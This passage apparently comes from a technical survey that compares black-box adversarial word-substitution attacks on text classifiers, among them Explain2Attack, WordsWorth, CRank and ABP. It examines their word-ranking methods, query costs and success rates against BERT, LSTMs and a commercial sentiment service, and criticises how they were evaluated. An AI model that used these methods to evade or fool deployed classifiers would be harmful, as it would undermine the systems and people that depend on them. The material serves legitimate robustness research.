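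| Target and dataset | Possible saving | Actual saving | Extra replacement queries | Extra words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 215 | 107 | 14% | 18% |
| BERT, MR | 20 | −2 | 14% | 14% |
| WordCNN, IMDB | 215 | 40 | 77% | 57% |
| WordCNN, Amazon MR | 100 | 29 | 25% | 30% |
| WordCNN, MR | 20 | 4 | 17% | 22% |
| WordLSTM, IMDB | 215 | 60 | 54% | 49% |
| WordLSTM, Amazon MR | 100 | 23 | 26% | 24% |
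| WordLSTM, MR | 20 | 3 | 17% | 16% |

Explain2Attack keeps half of the possible query saving against BERT on IMDB and less than a third everywhere else. The last two columns are similar, which suggests that it loses most of the rest by changing extra words. Against WordCNN on IMDB, the average number of words changed rises from 5.8 to 9.1. The selector's ranking is therefore clearly worse than leave-one-out, and Explain2Attack saves more queries on longer texts mainly because leave-one-out needs more queries for them.

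The loss is smaller against BERT, but the selector may not be the reason. TextFooler has to change 18.7 words per IMDB review to fool BERT even with its own ranking, so that ranking may give it less of an advantage there.

### Query efficiency

To combine success and cost in one figure, Hossam and colleagues define query efficiency as

QE = (accuracy before attack − accuracy after attack) / average queries

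Against BERT on IMDB, TextFooler lowers accuracy by (92.18 − 11.88)/980.5 = 0.082 percentage points per query, and Explain2Attack lowers it by 0.093. Explain2Attack has the larger drop per query in every case except BERT on MR, where its drop is 0.416 points and TextFooler's is 0.421.

The two attacks lower accuracy by almost the same amount, so the measure adds little information beyond the query counts. It could mislead in other comparisons because it favours attacks that stop early. An attack that lowered accuracy by only 20 points with an average of 50 queries would score 0.40, more than four times the score of either attack on BERT with IMDB.

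A second measure, queries per changed word, has a worse flaw, because changing more words improves it. Against BERT on MR, Explain2Attack used more queries and changed more words than TextFooler, yet it scored better, with 38.6 compared with 43.5.

The comparison also favours Explain2Attack because, for each target, Hossam and colleagues report results with whichever substitute dataset worked best. For IMDB, this was Yelp against BERT and WordCNN, but Amazon film reviews against WordLSTM. An attacker would have to try each dataset on the target to find this out, which would use preparation queries. The choice of network for the substitute also affected success, although the paper gives no figures for this.

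### Training on the target's outputs

In their 2021 follow-up, Hossam and colleagues tried two ways of fitting the selector to the target model. In the first, they trained on the probabilities the target returned for the substitute dataset's texts, instead of on that dataset's labels. In the second, they used the target's outputs for 5,000 of the 25,000 test texts from the target's own dataset. The table shows the average number of queries per attack.

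| Target and dataset | Original Explain2Attack | Outputs for substitute texts | Outputs for 5,000 test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, IMDB | 402.5 | 345.6 | 382.6 |
| WordCNN, Amazon MR | 351.7 | 337.8 | 352.2 |
| WordLSTM, IMDB | 440.2 | 652.7 | 444.4 |
| WordLSTM, Amazon MR | 368.7 | 336.0 | 357.2 |

After-attack accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points in every case. The average query counts exclude preparation queries. The second version needs 5,000 of these, and the first could need 560,000 if it used the whole Yelp training set.

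The first version is the more informative test because only the labels change. In three of the four cases, queries fell by 4% to 14%, so the original labels lacked some information about the target, though apparently not much. Against WordLSTM on IMDB, queries rose by 48%, to well above the roughly 500 that TextFooler needs, including those for ranking. Hossam and colleagues do not explain this increase. They also give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may come from chance variation in training.

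The second version is harder to interpret because the printed loss function compares the second network's output for a substitute text with the target's output for a different text. If the experiments followed this formula, the selector learned from labels unrelated to the texts, and it would be doubtful that its training matters much, since the query counts barely changed. Using more test texts also did not steadily improve the results, and most of the best results came from 15,000 texts or fewer.

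A learned ranking can be less effective than testing each word on the target, even when the attacker has much better access to the target than in Explain2Attack. In the earlier *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) used the target's gradients to train a similar selector to find words whose removal would change the prediction. With two words changed per IMDB review, this Gumbel Attack lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 25%. Greedy Attack, which tests each word and each replacement on the target, lowered it by 75%. Part of the gap comes from the replacements, which Gumbel Attack also predicts instead of testing on the target.

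However, Gumbel Attack's texts were about as successful against a different type of network trained on the same dataset as against the original. On IMDB, Greedy Attack's texts were less effective against the second network. Yang and colleagues' selector may have found words that matter to many models trained on the same data. This result is encouraging for transfer between models, but the experiment didn't test transfer between domains.

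### Do similar domains share important words?

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested this assumption more directly. They fine-tuned a separate BERT model on each of several datasets and compared how the models ranked the words of the same texts. When they ranked words by attention weights, the rankings from models trained on SST and IMDB, both film-review datasets, had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation between SST and Yelp, a business-review dataset, was 0.58. By this measure, switching from film reviews to business reviews changes the ranking only somewhat more than switching between two film-review datasets.

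Results were very different for other measures of importance. Two based on gradients produced strong correlations for every pair of datasets, but they were often little better than random at finding words the model relied on. Scaled attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, was the best at finding these words. On every dataset, masking the words it ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more than masking those ranked highest by any other measure. But its rankings had low correlations across domains, so the measure that would be most useful to an attacker is the one whose rankings agree least between domains.

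Explain2Attack gives examples of how rankings can differ with the training data. For "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", a line from a film review, the models trained on film reviews gave weight to "funny", while the Yelp model gave most weight to "behavior", so an attacker using the Yelp ranking would start with the wrong word. For a grocery review that began with "Delicious", the grocery model gave more weight to that word, while models trained on music products gave more weight to "good" and "would recommend".

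Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested pairs of BERT models in which the first selects words by scaled attention and the second predicts the label from those words alone. They trained both models on one domain and tested them on another without further training. The table compares the pairs' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances the two labels, with those of a BERT model that received the full text.

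| Training dataset | Test dataset | Full text | Selected words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | IMDB | 84.3 | 81.8 |
| SST | Yelp | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| IMDB | SST | 85.8 | 80.9 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| Yelp | SST | 86.8 | 59.3 |

Models trained on film reviews selected useful words from Yelp reviews, but models trained on Yelp were much worse at selecting useful words from film reviews. In a separate test where selectors and predictors were trained jointly, as in L2X, the pair trained on Yelp also did poorly on IMDB, scoring 73.3 compared with 84.5 for a model that received the full text. Chrysostomou and Aletras suspect that models learn more domain-specific words from Yelp because its training set is large.

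This seems to conflict with Explain2Attack's results, where Yelp was the best substitute for IMDB against two of the three target models. One possible reason is that these tests also depend on the second network, which Explain2Attack discards. The selector may still pick suitable words even when the second network cannot interpret them.

### Later attacks on BERT

The 2021 follow-up leaves out BERT, and a literature search found no later test of Explain2Attack on a transformer, the type of model BERT is. The closest test is in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, which ranks words partly with an attention model trained on another dataset. That model is trained on Yelp for attacks on IMDB, on IMDB for attacks on Yelp, and on SNLI for attacks on MNLI (both textual entailment datasets). One experiment removes the part of the ranking that depends on the target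 model. The table compares this version with a random order and with PWWS, which ranks words by querying the target. All the attacks are on BERT and use the same synonyms.

| Dataset | Random: success | Random: words changed | Attention: success | Attention: words changed | PWWS: success | PWWS: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.5% | 13.3% | 94.0% | 9.3% | 97.5% | 5.2% |
| Yelp | 87.3% | 15.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% | 93.8% | 7.3% |
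| MNLI | 88.8% | 14.3% | 92.4% | 11.7% | 96.8% | 7.1% |

On the two review datasets, the ranking learned on a different dataset is about halfway between a random order and PWWS on both measures. On MNLI, it is a little closer to the random order. The comparison with a random order is useful because neither Explain2Attack paper includes one.

The query counts raise a doubt about this result, though. On IMDB, the attention version used 851 queries and the random order used 508, even though the attention version changed fewer words and neither should need queries for ranking. The paper does not explain this gap. It compares the attention version only with the full method, which used 563 queries, and attributes the full method's lower count to skipping near-duplicate synonyms. Since the full method skips them only while ranking, the attention version may still have tested synonyms on the target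 at that stage. If those tests influenced the order, the attention scores alone would account for less of the improvement.

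## WordsWorth and CRank: scoring each word once and reusing the score

Explain2Attack runs its selector on every new text, so the same word can get a different score each time. In a simpler approach, the attacker scores each word once, stores the scores, and looks them up to rank the words of any new text. This assumes that a word's importance depends mostly on the word itself and only slightly on the sentence around it, so that "dreadful" makes a film review look negative wherever it appears.

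Attacks that change a single word give this assumption some support. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) reports that 49.2% of TextFooler's successful attacks on MR film reviews changed only one word, compared with 17.0% on AG News. SP-Attack, which always changes exactly one word, succeeded on 93.5% of the MR reviews and 82.7% of the news items. According to the paper, an attacker who knows a word that reliably changes the prediction can avoid the queries that ranking normally takes. But these success rates don't show how often the same word works in different sentences.

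WordsWorth and CRank both score words by querying the target model about once per vocabulary word, then store the scores. Ranking the words in a text takes no further queries if all of them have stored scores, but the queries used to compute those scores are preparation queries.

### WordsWorth: one word as the whole input

WordsWorth sends the target model a single word from the training vocabulary and uses the output as that word's score. In *Local vs. Global Interpretations for NLP*, Shakeel (2020) calls these scores a good proxy for leave-one-out scores in text classification. Shakeel also uses them to explain a convolutional network trained on IMDB reviews, by testing single words at every position in the input.

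The preparation takes the same number of queries however many texts the attacker has. *Targeting the Most Important Words Across the Entire Corpus* (Marzban, Thomas and Crick, 2021) counts about 23,000 different words in 43,000 IMDB reviews, after dropping stop words and words that occur only once. Scoring each word once would take as many queries as leave-one-out ranking on 107 reviews of average length. Testing each word at 200 positions would take 4.6 million queries, as many as ranking about 21,000 reviews.

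WordsWorth measures what a word adds to an empty text, while leave-one-out, at the other extreme, measures what it adds to the rest of the full text. In the earlier review with "dull", "tedious" and "slow", the synonyms "dull" and "tedious" raise the model's confidence most when each appears alone, so WordsWorth ranks them first. The Shapley value also ranks them first, but leave-one-out does not.

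Leave-one-out handles phrases better than scoring each word alone. If a three-word phrase is worth 0.60 only when complete, leave-one-out gives each of its words 0.60, while scoring them alone gives each word zero.

The original WordsWorth paper found that the scores suit convolutional networks better than LSTMs. This is likely because a convolutional filter responds to a few neighbouring words at a time, so most of the text cannot affect its response to a given word. In an LSTM, the response to each word depends on all the words before it.

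### CRank and the "dumb" example

CRank, by Chen and Liu, also isolates the word but surrounds it with masks. Their example is the sentence "it's dumb, but more importantly, it's just not scary". Leave-one-out would mask "dumb" and keep the rest, but CRank does the reverse. It sends the target model "dumb" with three masks on each side and records the confidence in the original label:

CRank(w) = F_y(mask, mask, mask, w, mask, mask, mask)

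This input contains nothing else from the sentence, so the score also applies to any other text with the same label that contains "dumb". If the target returns its confidence in every label, one query gives the word's score for each label. Unlike leave-one-out, CRank does not subtract one confidence from another. Subtracting the model's output for masks alone would lower every word's score by the same amount and leave the order unchanged.

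Chen and Liu also tried putting all six masks before the word, putting them all after it, and using no masks, which gives the same kind of input as WordsWorth. They chose six masks because shorter sequences gave unstable results. The success rate stabilized with more than four masks, but they tested this only on a convolutional network and the short sentences of SST-2.

The attack changes words in ranked order. It either replaces a letter with a similar-looking Unicode character or inserts an invisible space, so the word looks almost the same to a reader but the model does not recognize it. The attack queries the target after each change and keeps the change only if confidence falls. In the example, the network was initially 77% confident that the review was negative. After changes to "dumb" and "scary", it labelled the review positive with 62% confidence.

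This replacement step needs one query per word and no synonyms, so the results don't show how well CRank would rank words for an attack like TextFooler.

### What the average hides

Chen and Liu attacked a word-level CNN and a word-level LSTM on SST-2, IMDB and AG News, using the first 1,000 test texts of each dataset. The table gives averages over the six model-dataset pairs.

| Ranking | Success | Words changed | Queries |
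|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 66.87% | 11.81% | 102 |
| CRank, word in the middle | 65.91% | 12.76% | 25 |
| CRank, word last | 64.79% | 12.60% | 26 |
| CRank, word first | 63.36% | 12.90% | 28 |
| CRank, bare word | 62.94% | 13.05% | 28 |
| CRankPlus | 66.09% | 12.84% | 26 |
| Leave-one-out, repeated after every change | 78.30% | 11.41% | 253 |

With the word in the middle of the masks, CRank used 75% fewer queries than leave-one-out, and its success rate was only one percentage point lower. Adding the masks raised success by about three points over scoring the word alone. Ranking the words again after every change raised success by 11 points over ordinary leave-one-out, so some of a word's importance depends on the rest of the text. Stored scores cannot provide this gain because they stay the same when the text changes.

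The loss of one point is an average of very different results.

| Dataset | Average words | Success, leave-one-out | Success, CRank | Queries, leave-one-out | Queries, CRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17 | 75.92% | 75.59% | 23 | 12 |
| IMDB | 266 | 73.17% | 62.79% | 233 | 43 |
| AG News | 38 | 51.53% | 59.37% | 50 | 21 |

On IMDB, CRank lost more than ten points, and a gain of nearly eight on AG News offset most of that. IMDB also accounts for most of the average saving in queries, so CRank saves the most queries on the dataset where it loses the most points. The loss may occur because a long review contains many words that sound positive or negative on their own but have little effect in context, such as those in a plot summary.

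The gain on AG News may come from overlap between words. A sports report can mention a team, a score and a league. Removing any one of them changes the prediction little because the others remain, as with "dull" and "tedious". Leave-one-out therefore gives all three low scores, while CRank gives them high ones. Chen and Liu suggest instead that CRank suits tasks with more than two labels, but the two explanations are hard to separate with only one such dataset.

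Averaged over the three datasets, CRank lowered attack success by 0.9 points against the CNN and 1.0 points against the LSTM. These similar drops give little support to the idea that context-free scores suit convolutional networks better, although the averages could hide differences between datasets.

Chen and Liu do not say whether their query counts include the queries used to score new words. If they do, those queries are averaged over 1,000 texts, and an attacker with fewer texts would need more queries per text. If they don't, the true average is higher. For example, if the 1,000 IMDB reviews contained 20,000 different words, scoring them would add 20 queries per review and raise the average from 43 to 63. In either case, CRank saves almost no queries on a single text, since nearly every word is new.

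### CRankPlus

CRankPlus adjusts the stored scores as attacks proceed. When a word contributes to a successful adversarial text, its score S rises to S × (1 + α); otherwise, it falls to S × (1 − α). Chen and Liu normally keep α below 0.05 to avoid sudden jumps.

The adjustment raised average success by only 0.18 points, which they attribute to a weak update rule. Even with α at 0.05, a word with a score of 0.60 needs nine successes in a row to overtake one that stays at 0.90, and most words appear in too few of the 1,000 texts for that to happen.

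### Where a single score must fail

A context-free score is wrong whenever a word's effect depends on its neighbours. Negation is the simplest case. If a classifier labels "not funny" as negative, it must be using both words, but "funny" alone gives low confidence in the negative label, so CRank ranks it near the bottom and the attacker tries it late or not at all. PivotAttack's example, "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", has the same problem because "hard" and "resist" each sound negative alone.

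Irony has the same effect over a longer distance. A review that calls a film "a triumph" and then lists its failures is negative, but "triumph" gets one of the lowest scores for the negative label. Words with several senses are a problem mainly in topic classification. "Jordan" is strong evidence of world news when it means the country and of sport when it means the basketball player, so its stored scores cannot be right for both.

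Storing scores for pairs of words as well would catch some of these cases, but 23,000 words form about 264 million pairs. And as the "taxes" example showed, even a correct score for each word can lead to the wrong combination.

Tests usually skip texts that the target model already misclassifies, which hides some of the failures of context-free scores. These scores fail on negated and ironic reviews, which a classifier that relies on single words is also likely to get wrong. The CNN that Chen and Liu attacked was right on 81% of IMDB reviews, so the test left out about a fifth of them. In Hossam and colleagues' experiments, BERT was right on 92% of IMDB reviews. A test on BERT would therefore include many reviews that the CNN misclassifies, and CRank would probably do worse on them.

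### Reused scores on transformers

Most text classifiers today are pre-trained transformers, so a CNN and an LSTM that read whole words do not represent them. Chen and Liu list not testing BERT as a limitation of their study. A literature search found no later test of CRank or WordsWorth on a transformer, so evidence on transformers has to come from other attacks that reuse one score per word.

Marzban and colleagues included a small transformer, which they built from scratch. Their attack needs no queries for its scores. The attacker trains a CNN on part of the dataset and adds up how strongly each word's vector w activates its filters:

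importance(w) = Σ_f Σ_s Σ_i |w_i · Filter_{f,s,i}|

The sum runs over the filters f, the word positions s within each filter and the components i of the vector. Taking absolute values makes this a crude measure. For example, the vector (1, 1) and the filter (1, −1) produce a response of zero in the network, but the formula counts them as 2. The score also doesn't take the label into account, so "wonderful" ranks just as high in a negative review as in a positive one.

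Even so, the scores worked about as well as a slower ranking. Marzban and colleagues compared them with DeepWordBug's method, which scores the words of each text separately. They ran that method on their own LSTM. Both attacks swapped two letters in each of the top 10, 20 or 40 words. On IMDB, DeepWordBug lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point more than the corpus-wide scores did, averaged over a CNN, an LSTM and the transformer. On Stack Overflow questions with 20 possible tags, the corpus-wide scores lowered it by 4.6 points more than DeepWordBug did. Finding the words to attack in 40,000 texts took 164 seconds with the corpus-wide scores and 6,323 seconds with DeepWordBug.

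These tests provide little evidence about attacks that change only a few words, because 40 changes are about a fifth of a typical text. The scores also failed when the attacker took them from another domain. On Stack Overflow, scores from IMDB did worse than choosing words at random, presumably because words that matter in film reviews rarely indicate a programming language.

*A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) is the closest test on BERT. The attack starts with TextFooler's leave-one-out ranking. As queries accumulate, it fits a logistic regression that predicts from the words of each altered text whether the text fooled the target. Each word's coefficient then becomes its score in later texts. The scores come from complete texts instead of isolated words, and from queries the attack makes anyway, so they need no separate preparation.

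On IMDB, replacing only TextFooler's ranking cut the average number of queries from 1,134 to 430. BERT's accuracy after the attack was 12.1%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, but the share of words changed rose from 6.1% to 8.7%. The reused scores therefore seem to give a worse order, as Explain2Attack's ranking did.

The size of the saving is harder to believe. TextFooler needs about 216 queries to rank the words in an average review, so a perfect ranking with no queries would still leave 918 for replacements. Li and Yang report less than half of that, although their attack changes more words. Their TextFooler figures exactly match those Jin and colleagues published in 2019, but BERT's accuracy before the attack is 87.8% in one paper and 90.9% in the other. The two attacks may have run on different texts or with different limits on synonyms. If so, the ranking accounts for only part of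 the difference.

Gniewkowski's reused SHAP scores did far worse than TextFooler against BERT on AG News. CRank beat leave-one-out on the same dataset, but it could change any word it ranked highly, whereas Gniewkowski's attack did not change named entities.

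## Adversarial Boosting Preference: importance from records of past attacks

CRank and WordsWorth score a word outside any real sentence. An attacker can instead run an ordinary attack on many texts and record which replacements it made and how well they worked. Some attacks already keep such records, but only for one text at a time. TextHacker's weight table starts at zero for every text. LBA, by Guo and colleagues, also starts from zero for each text and scores each position by how often changing it has flipped the label. It puts these counts through a softmax, so a position with three recorded flips gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of a position with one.

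Yu, Chen and He (2024), in *Query-Efficient Textual Adversarial Example Generation for Black-Box Attacks*, use records of past attacks to rank words in new texts. They derive their score, Adversarial Boosting Preference (ABP), from running PWWS on about 10,000 training texts. PWWS ranks words by saliency and by the effect of their best synonym.

### From counts to scores

For a word w and a synonym s, ABP multiplies two quantities:

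P(w, s) = N(w, s) / N(w)

I(w, s) = average fall in the model's output for the correct label when s replaces w

A(w, s) = P(w, s) · I(w, s)

N(w) is the number of times w occurs in the training texts, and N(w, s) is the number of times PWWS replaced w with s. Each word has up to 30 synonyms, taken from its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors. The attacker keeps separate scores for each label, since replacing "good" is useful in positive reviews and replacing "bad" in negative ones. A word's importance is the highest score among its synonyms.

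Suppose PWWS leaves these records for negative film reviews:

| Word | Occurrences | Replacement | Times used | P | Average fall (I) | Score (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tedious | 10 | lengthy | 6 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.150 |
| dull | 50 | drab | 20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 |
| dull | 50 | muted | 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| slow | 100 | gradual | 10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.045 |

When a new negative review contains all three words, the attacker ranks them "tedious", "dull", "slow", and already knows which synonym to use for each.

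N(w, s) cancels when P and I are multiplied, which leaves a simpler formula:

A(w, s) = (sum of the falls from replacing w with s) / N(w)

The score is therefore the average fall per occurrence of the word, counting occurrences where PWWS did not make that substitution as zero. Replacing "dull" with "drab" caused a total fall of 20 × 0.30 = 6.0 over 50 occurrences of "dull", or an average of 0.12 per occurrence.

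Some of those zeros may occur because PWWS chose another synonym, which lowers the score of a word with several good ones. "Drab" and "muted" together caused a fall of 0.17 per occurrence of "dull", more than the 0.15 for "tedious", but "dull" ranks lower because only its best synonym counts. PWWS also stops once the label changes, so a word that often appears with a stronger one gets many zeros, and its score will be too low for texts without the stronger word.

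Rare words, by contrast, can score too high because the formula does not correct for small counts. A word that occurs once, and whose only replacement lowers the output by 0.50, gets a score of 0.50 and outranks every word in the table. This may be why the highest scores on MR include unusual words such as "bonehead" in positive reviews and "wearisome" in negative ones.

### Replacing a quarter of the words

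The ABPfree variant sends nothing to the target model during the attack. It ranks the words of a text by importance and replaces the top 25% with their best synonyms. In one example, it changed "Oliveira seems to pursue silent film representation with every mournful composition" to "Oliveira ostensibly to pursue silent film representation with every pained composition". This changed BERT's label from positive to negative but left the sentence without a main verb.

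Yu and colleagues compare ABPfree with universal triggers, short strings of words that an attacker adds to every text. The trigger for the Oliveira sentence was "None is in". Like ABPfree, triggers need no queries during the attack, but finding them takes more access than ABP does. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla text models, lists universal triggers among white-box attacks.

The table shows success rates when both methods had prepared on the target model itself.

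| Target | IMDB: trigger | IMDB: ABPfree | SST: trigger | SST: ABPfree | MR: trigger | MR: ABPfree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 39.1% | 98.7% | 78.4% | 63.0% | 80.6% | 68.3% |
| ALBERT | 82.4% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 73.4% | 99.2% | 78.6% |
| LSTM | 96.7% | 99.9% | 95.3% | 62.0% | 99.7% | 84.6% |

ALBERT is a smaller relative of BERT. ABPfree did better on the long IMDB reviews and worse on the short texts of SST and MR, and its advantage on IMDB was large only against BERT. NUTS, a second kind of trigger, is meant to read more naturally. Against BERT, it succeeded on only 3.9% of IMDB reviews, 25.8% of SST texts and 20.1% of MR reviews.

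The IMDB result is weak evidence of the ranking's quality. The reviews average 253 words in this study, so ABPfree replaces about 63 words per review, and only a very poor ranking would miss every influential word. The study does not compare ABPfree with replacing a random quarter of the words. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, even an attack that replaced words in random order fooled BERT on about 90% of IMDB reviews with about half as many changes as ABPfree, although it chose its synonyms by querying the target. On MR, ABPfree replaces only about five words, so the result depends more on the ranking.

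Ten volunteers who judged versions of 50 MR reviews found ABPfree's texts more natural than those with triggers. They called 70.8% of the ABPfree texts natural, compared with 15.2% of the texts with ordinary triggers, 38.1% of those with NUTS triggers and 86.5% of the originals. They did not judge whether the texts kept their meaning, and they saw no IMDB reviews with 63 replaced words.

### Guiding a search

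The other main variant, ABPguide, queries the target but uses the stored scores to decide what to try. It has three stages:

1. Greedy search replaces words in order of importance, each with its best synonym, and queries the target after every replacement until the label changes.
2. If the attack runs out of words, a guided walk makes up to 100 further attempts. Each picks up to two positions with probability proportional to their importance, and then picks synonyms in proportion to their scores.
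3. Once the label has changed, pruning makes up to 20 attempts to restore original words, starting more often with unimportant ones, and keeps each restoration that leaves the label wrong.

None of these stages uses confidence scores, so an attacker with hard-label access could run ABPguide. However, the attacker could not collect the records for it on the same target, because PWWS needs those scores.

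These are the results against BERT, with records that also came from BERT:

| Dataset | PWWS: success | PWWS: words changed | PWWS: queries | ABPguide: success | ABPguide: words changed | ABPguide: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 100.0% | 2.6% | 4,681 | 99.9% | 3.0% | 28 |
| SST | 88.7% | 12.0% | 362 | 85.4% | 13.3% | 28 |
| MR | 88.9% | 10.7% | 398 | 89.3% | 11.9% | 25 |

ABPguide comes within about three points of PWWS's success rate with a small fraction of the queries, but changes slightly more words. PSO, a score-based attack that improves a population of candidate texts, succeeded on more than 99% of the SST and MR texts but needed over 1,600 queries per text.

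The baseline PWWS needs many queries because it tests every synonym first. When Yu and colleagues allowed only four queries per MR review, PWWS succeeded on none of the reviews, PSO on about 2%, and ABPguide on 71.6%.

That 71.6% is also higher than the 68.3% for ABPfree, which replaces about five words in an average MR review without checking the result. Without checking, the attacker can't tell when to stop, and some of ABPfree's later replacements may undo the effect of earlier ones.

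An ablation on MR breaks down the average of 25 queries by stage. Greedy search alone succeeded on 85.2% of reviews with an average of three queries. Adding the guided walk raised the success rate to 89.3% and the average to 14 queries. The attack still failed on about 11% of reviews, which would account for nearly all of the added queries if each used all 100 attempts. Pruning added another 11 queries and lowered the share of words changed from 16.0% to 11.9%, a difference of less than one word in an average review.

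### Preparation queries

The query counts above exclude the queries used in the attacks that produced the records. PWWS averages 4,681 queries per IMDB review, so attacking 10,000 reviews takes about 47 million. Attacking 9,662 MR texts at 398 queries each takes 3.8 million.

Yu and colleagues tested at most 1,000 texts per dataset. Spread over 1,000 IMDB reviews, the preparation adds about 46,800 queries per review, which brings ABPguide's total to ten times that of PWWS. An attacker who gathers the records on the target saves 4,653 queries per later review compared with PWWS, so the savings offset the preparation after about 10,060 reviews. This is close to the number of preparation texts because each of those takes as many queries as an ordinary PWWS attack. Compared with TextFooler, at the query count Jin and colleagues report for IMDB, offsetting the preparation would take more than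 42,000 reviews.

The attacker can reduce the preparation by considering fewer synonyms or using fewer texts. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, took synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and their PWWS attacks on MR needed only about 98 queries each. With that smaller set of synonyms, the MR records would take about 950,000 queries. When Yu and colleagues used fewer texts, success fell. They describe the relationship as logarithmic, so each halving of the number of texts lowers success by about the same amount.

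An attacker who runs PWWS on their own model needs no preparation queries to the target. At 10 milliseconds per evaluation, 47 million evaluations take about five and a half days. The attacker can then reuse the records against any number of targets, as long as the records still work on them.

### Records from another model

Yu and colleagues tested this for ABPfree on MR by using records from one model to attack another. The columns for other models show the range across the two possible sources of records.

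| Target | ABPfree, target's own records | ABPfree, another model's records | PWWS texts made on another model | Trigger found on another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.3% | 44.7–48.2% | 22.8–33.5% | 0.8–45.1% |
| ALBERT | 78.6% | 56.3–57.5% | 33.2–40.6% | 34.5–42.9% |
| LSTM | 84.6% | 49.7–51.5% | 38.0–39.7% | 2.1–57.3% |

ABPfree's success rate drops by 20 to 35 percentage points when it uses another model's records. It averages 51% over the six pairs, which is the relevant figure for an attacker with no access to the target. Transferred PWWS texts average 35% and triggers 30%. Part of ABPfree's lead over PWWS comes from changing more of the text. ABPfree replaces 25% of the words, while PWWS stops once it has fooled its own model and replaces only about 11%.

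The choice of source model made little difference. Records from ALBERT worked better on BERT than records from the LSTM, but only by 3.5 points. The direction of that gap is consistent with a study of 63 models, in which Yuan and colleagues found that the way a model splits text affects transfer more than its architecture does. BERT and ALBERT both split words into pieces, whereas word-based models such as the LSTMs in that study do not.

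ABPguide's transfer results come from finished texts, made by querying one model and then sent to another. Against BERT, texts made on ALBERT succeeded for 28.3% of the reviews, and texts made on the LSTM for 23.2%. Pruning had brought the texts close to the first model's decision boundary, so it is not surprising that many failed on another model. An attacker would be more likely to keep the records and run the search again on the new target, which these results don't test.

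A test on Amazon's commercial sentiment analysis service comes closest to that. The records all came from the researchers' own models and guided a search that queried the service. With records pooled from three models and three datasets, the attack succeeded on 96% of 50 MR reviews. PWWS needed around 500 queries per review, and PSO around 1,500. The sample is small, but the result suggests that records from other models can guide a search well even when they are too imprecise to replace it.

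### Records from another dataset

The records can also come from different texts. These are ABPfree's success rates when the models are all BERT:

| Source of the records | Attack on IMDB | Attack on SST | Attack on MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 98.7% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| SST | 90.3% | 63.0% | 68.2% |
| MR | 87.2% | 69.5% | 68.3% |

Attack records from SST and MR are interchangeable here, but the two datasets are hardly separate domains, because SST's sentences come from the MR collection. MR records even work better on SST than SST's own, possibly because SST's training texts are mostly fragments, averaging 10 words, and so give PWWS fewer words to choose from.

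Records from IMDB work much worse on short texts. PWWS changes only about seven words in a 253-word review, so even a strong word often goes unreplaced and receives a zero each time. With records from short texts, success on IMDB stays near 90%, again in large part because of the 63 replacements. All three datasets contain film reviews, so the experiment does not test a change of subject like the one from Yelp to IMDB in Explain2Attack.

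Querying the target recovers much of the loss. With IMDB records, ABPguide succeeded on 75.5% of SST texts and 75.6% of MR reviews, compared with 85.4% and 89.3% using each dataset's own records. The paper does not report how many queries this took.

### Testing every replacement

Replacement rules that apply to any text without a new search go back at least to *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification* (2019), which used an evolutionary algorithm to find them. Yuan and colleagues (2020) developed rules that are closer to ABP. For every word in every training text, they tried every synonym on a group of six models and averaged the effect for each label. The effect is the fall in the correct label's score plus the rise in the scores of the others. To attack a new text, they applied the highest-scoring rules, changing up to 30% of the words.

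This average avoids the zeros in ABP because it covers every occurrence of a word, not only those where an attack chose a particular synonym. Yuan and colleagues also built a version that uses no model. It scores a replacement by how much more strongly the original word is associated with the correct label in the training data than its synonym is.

| Dataset and targets | Rules from six models | Rules from label statistics | PWWS, querying the target |
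|---|---|---|---|
| MR, all 63 models | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% |
| MR, BERT family | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% |
| AG News, all 63 models | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% |
| AG News, BERT family | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% |

On MR, rules from label statistics alone achieve most of what rules from the six models do, so much of the information in attack records may be about the dataset rather than any particular classifier. The models add considerably more on AG News. Against the BERT family on MR, both sets of rules fall well short of PWWS, which needed only about 98 queries.

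The 63 targets include the six models used to make the rules, so the averages are somewhat too favourable. A separate test on SNLI, a textual entailment dataset, used three targets that were not used to make the rules. Against XLNet, a transformer, the rules succeeded on 68.4% of texts, and TextFooler succeeded on 67.7% with about 24 queries. Against the other two, the rules were at most two percentage points behind TextFooler.

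*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), which attacks models that match images with captions, also adds up word scores over a training set. It masks each word in turn, measures how far this moves the caption from the original caption and image, and totals the results for each word. It then replaces one word in each new caption with one of the highest-scoring words. These totals determine only which word to insert, whereas ABP's scores also determine which word to remove.

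### Word order or choice of synonym

An ABP score reflects both which words to change and what to change them to. Yu and colleagues do not test these separately. Their ablation removes stages of the search, but every version uses the same word ranking and the same synonyms. Replacing a random quarter of the words with their best recorded synonyms would show how much the ranking contributes, and keeping the ranking but picking synonyms at random would show how much the synonyms contribute.

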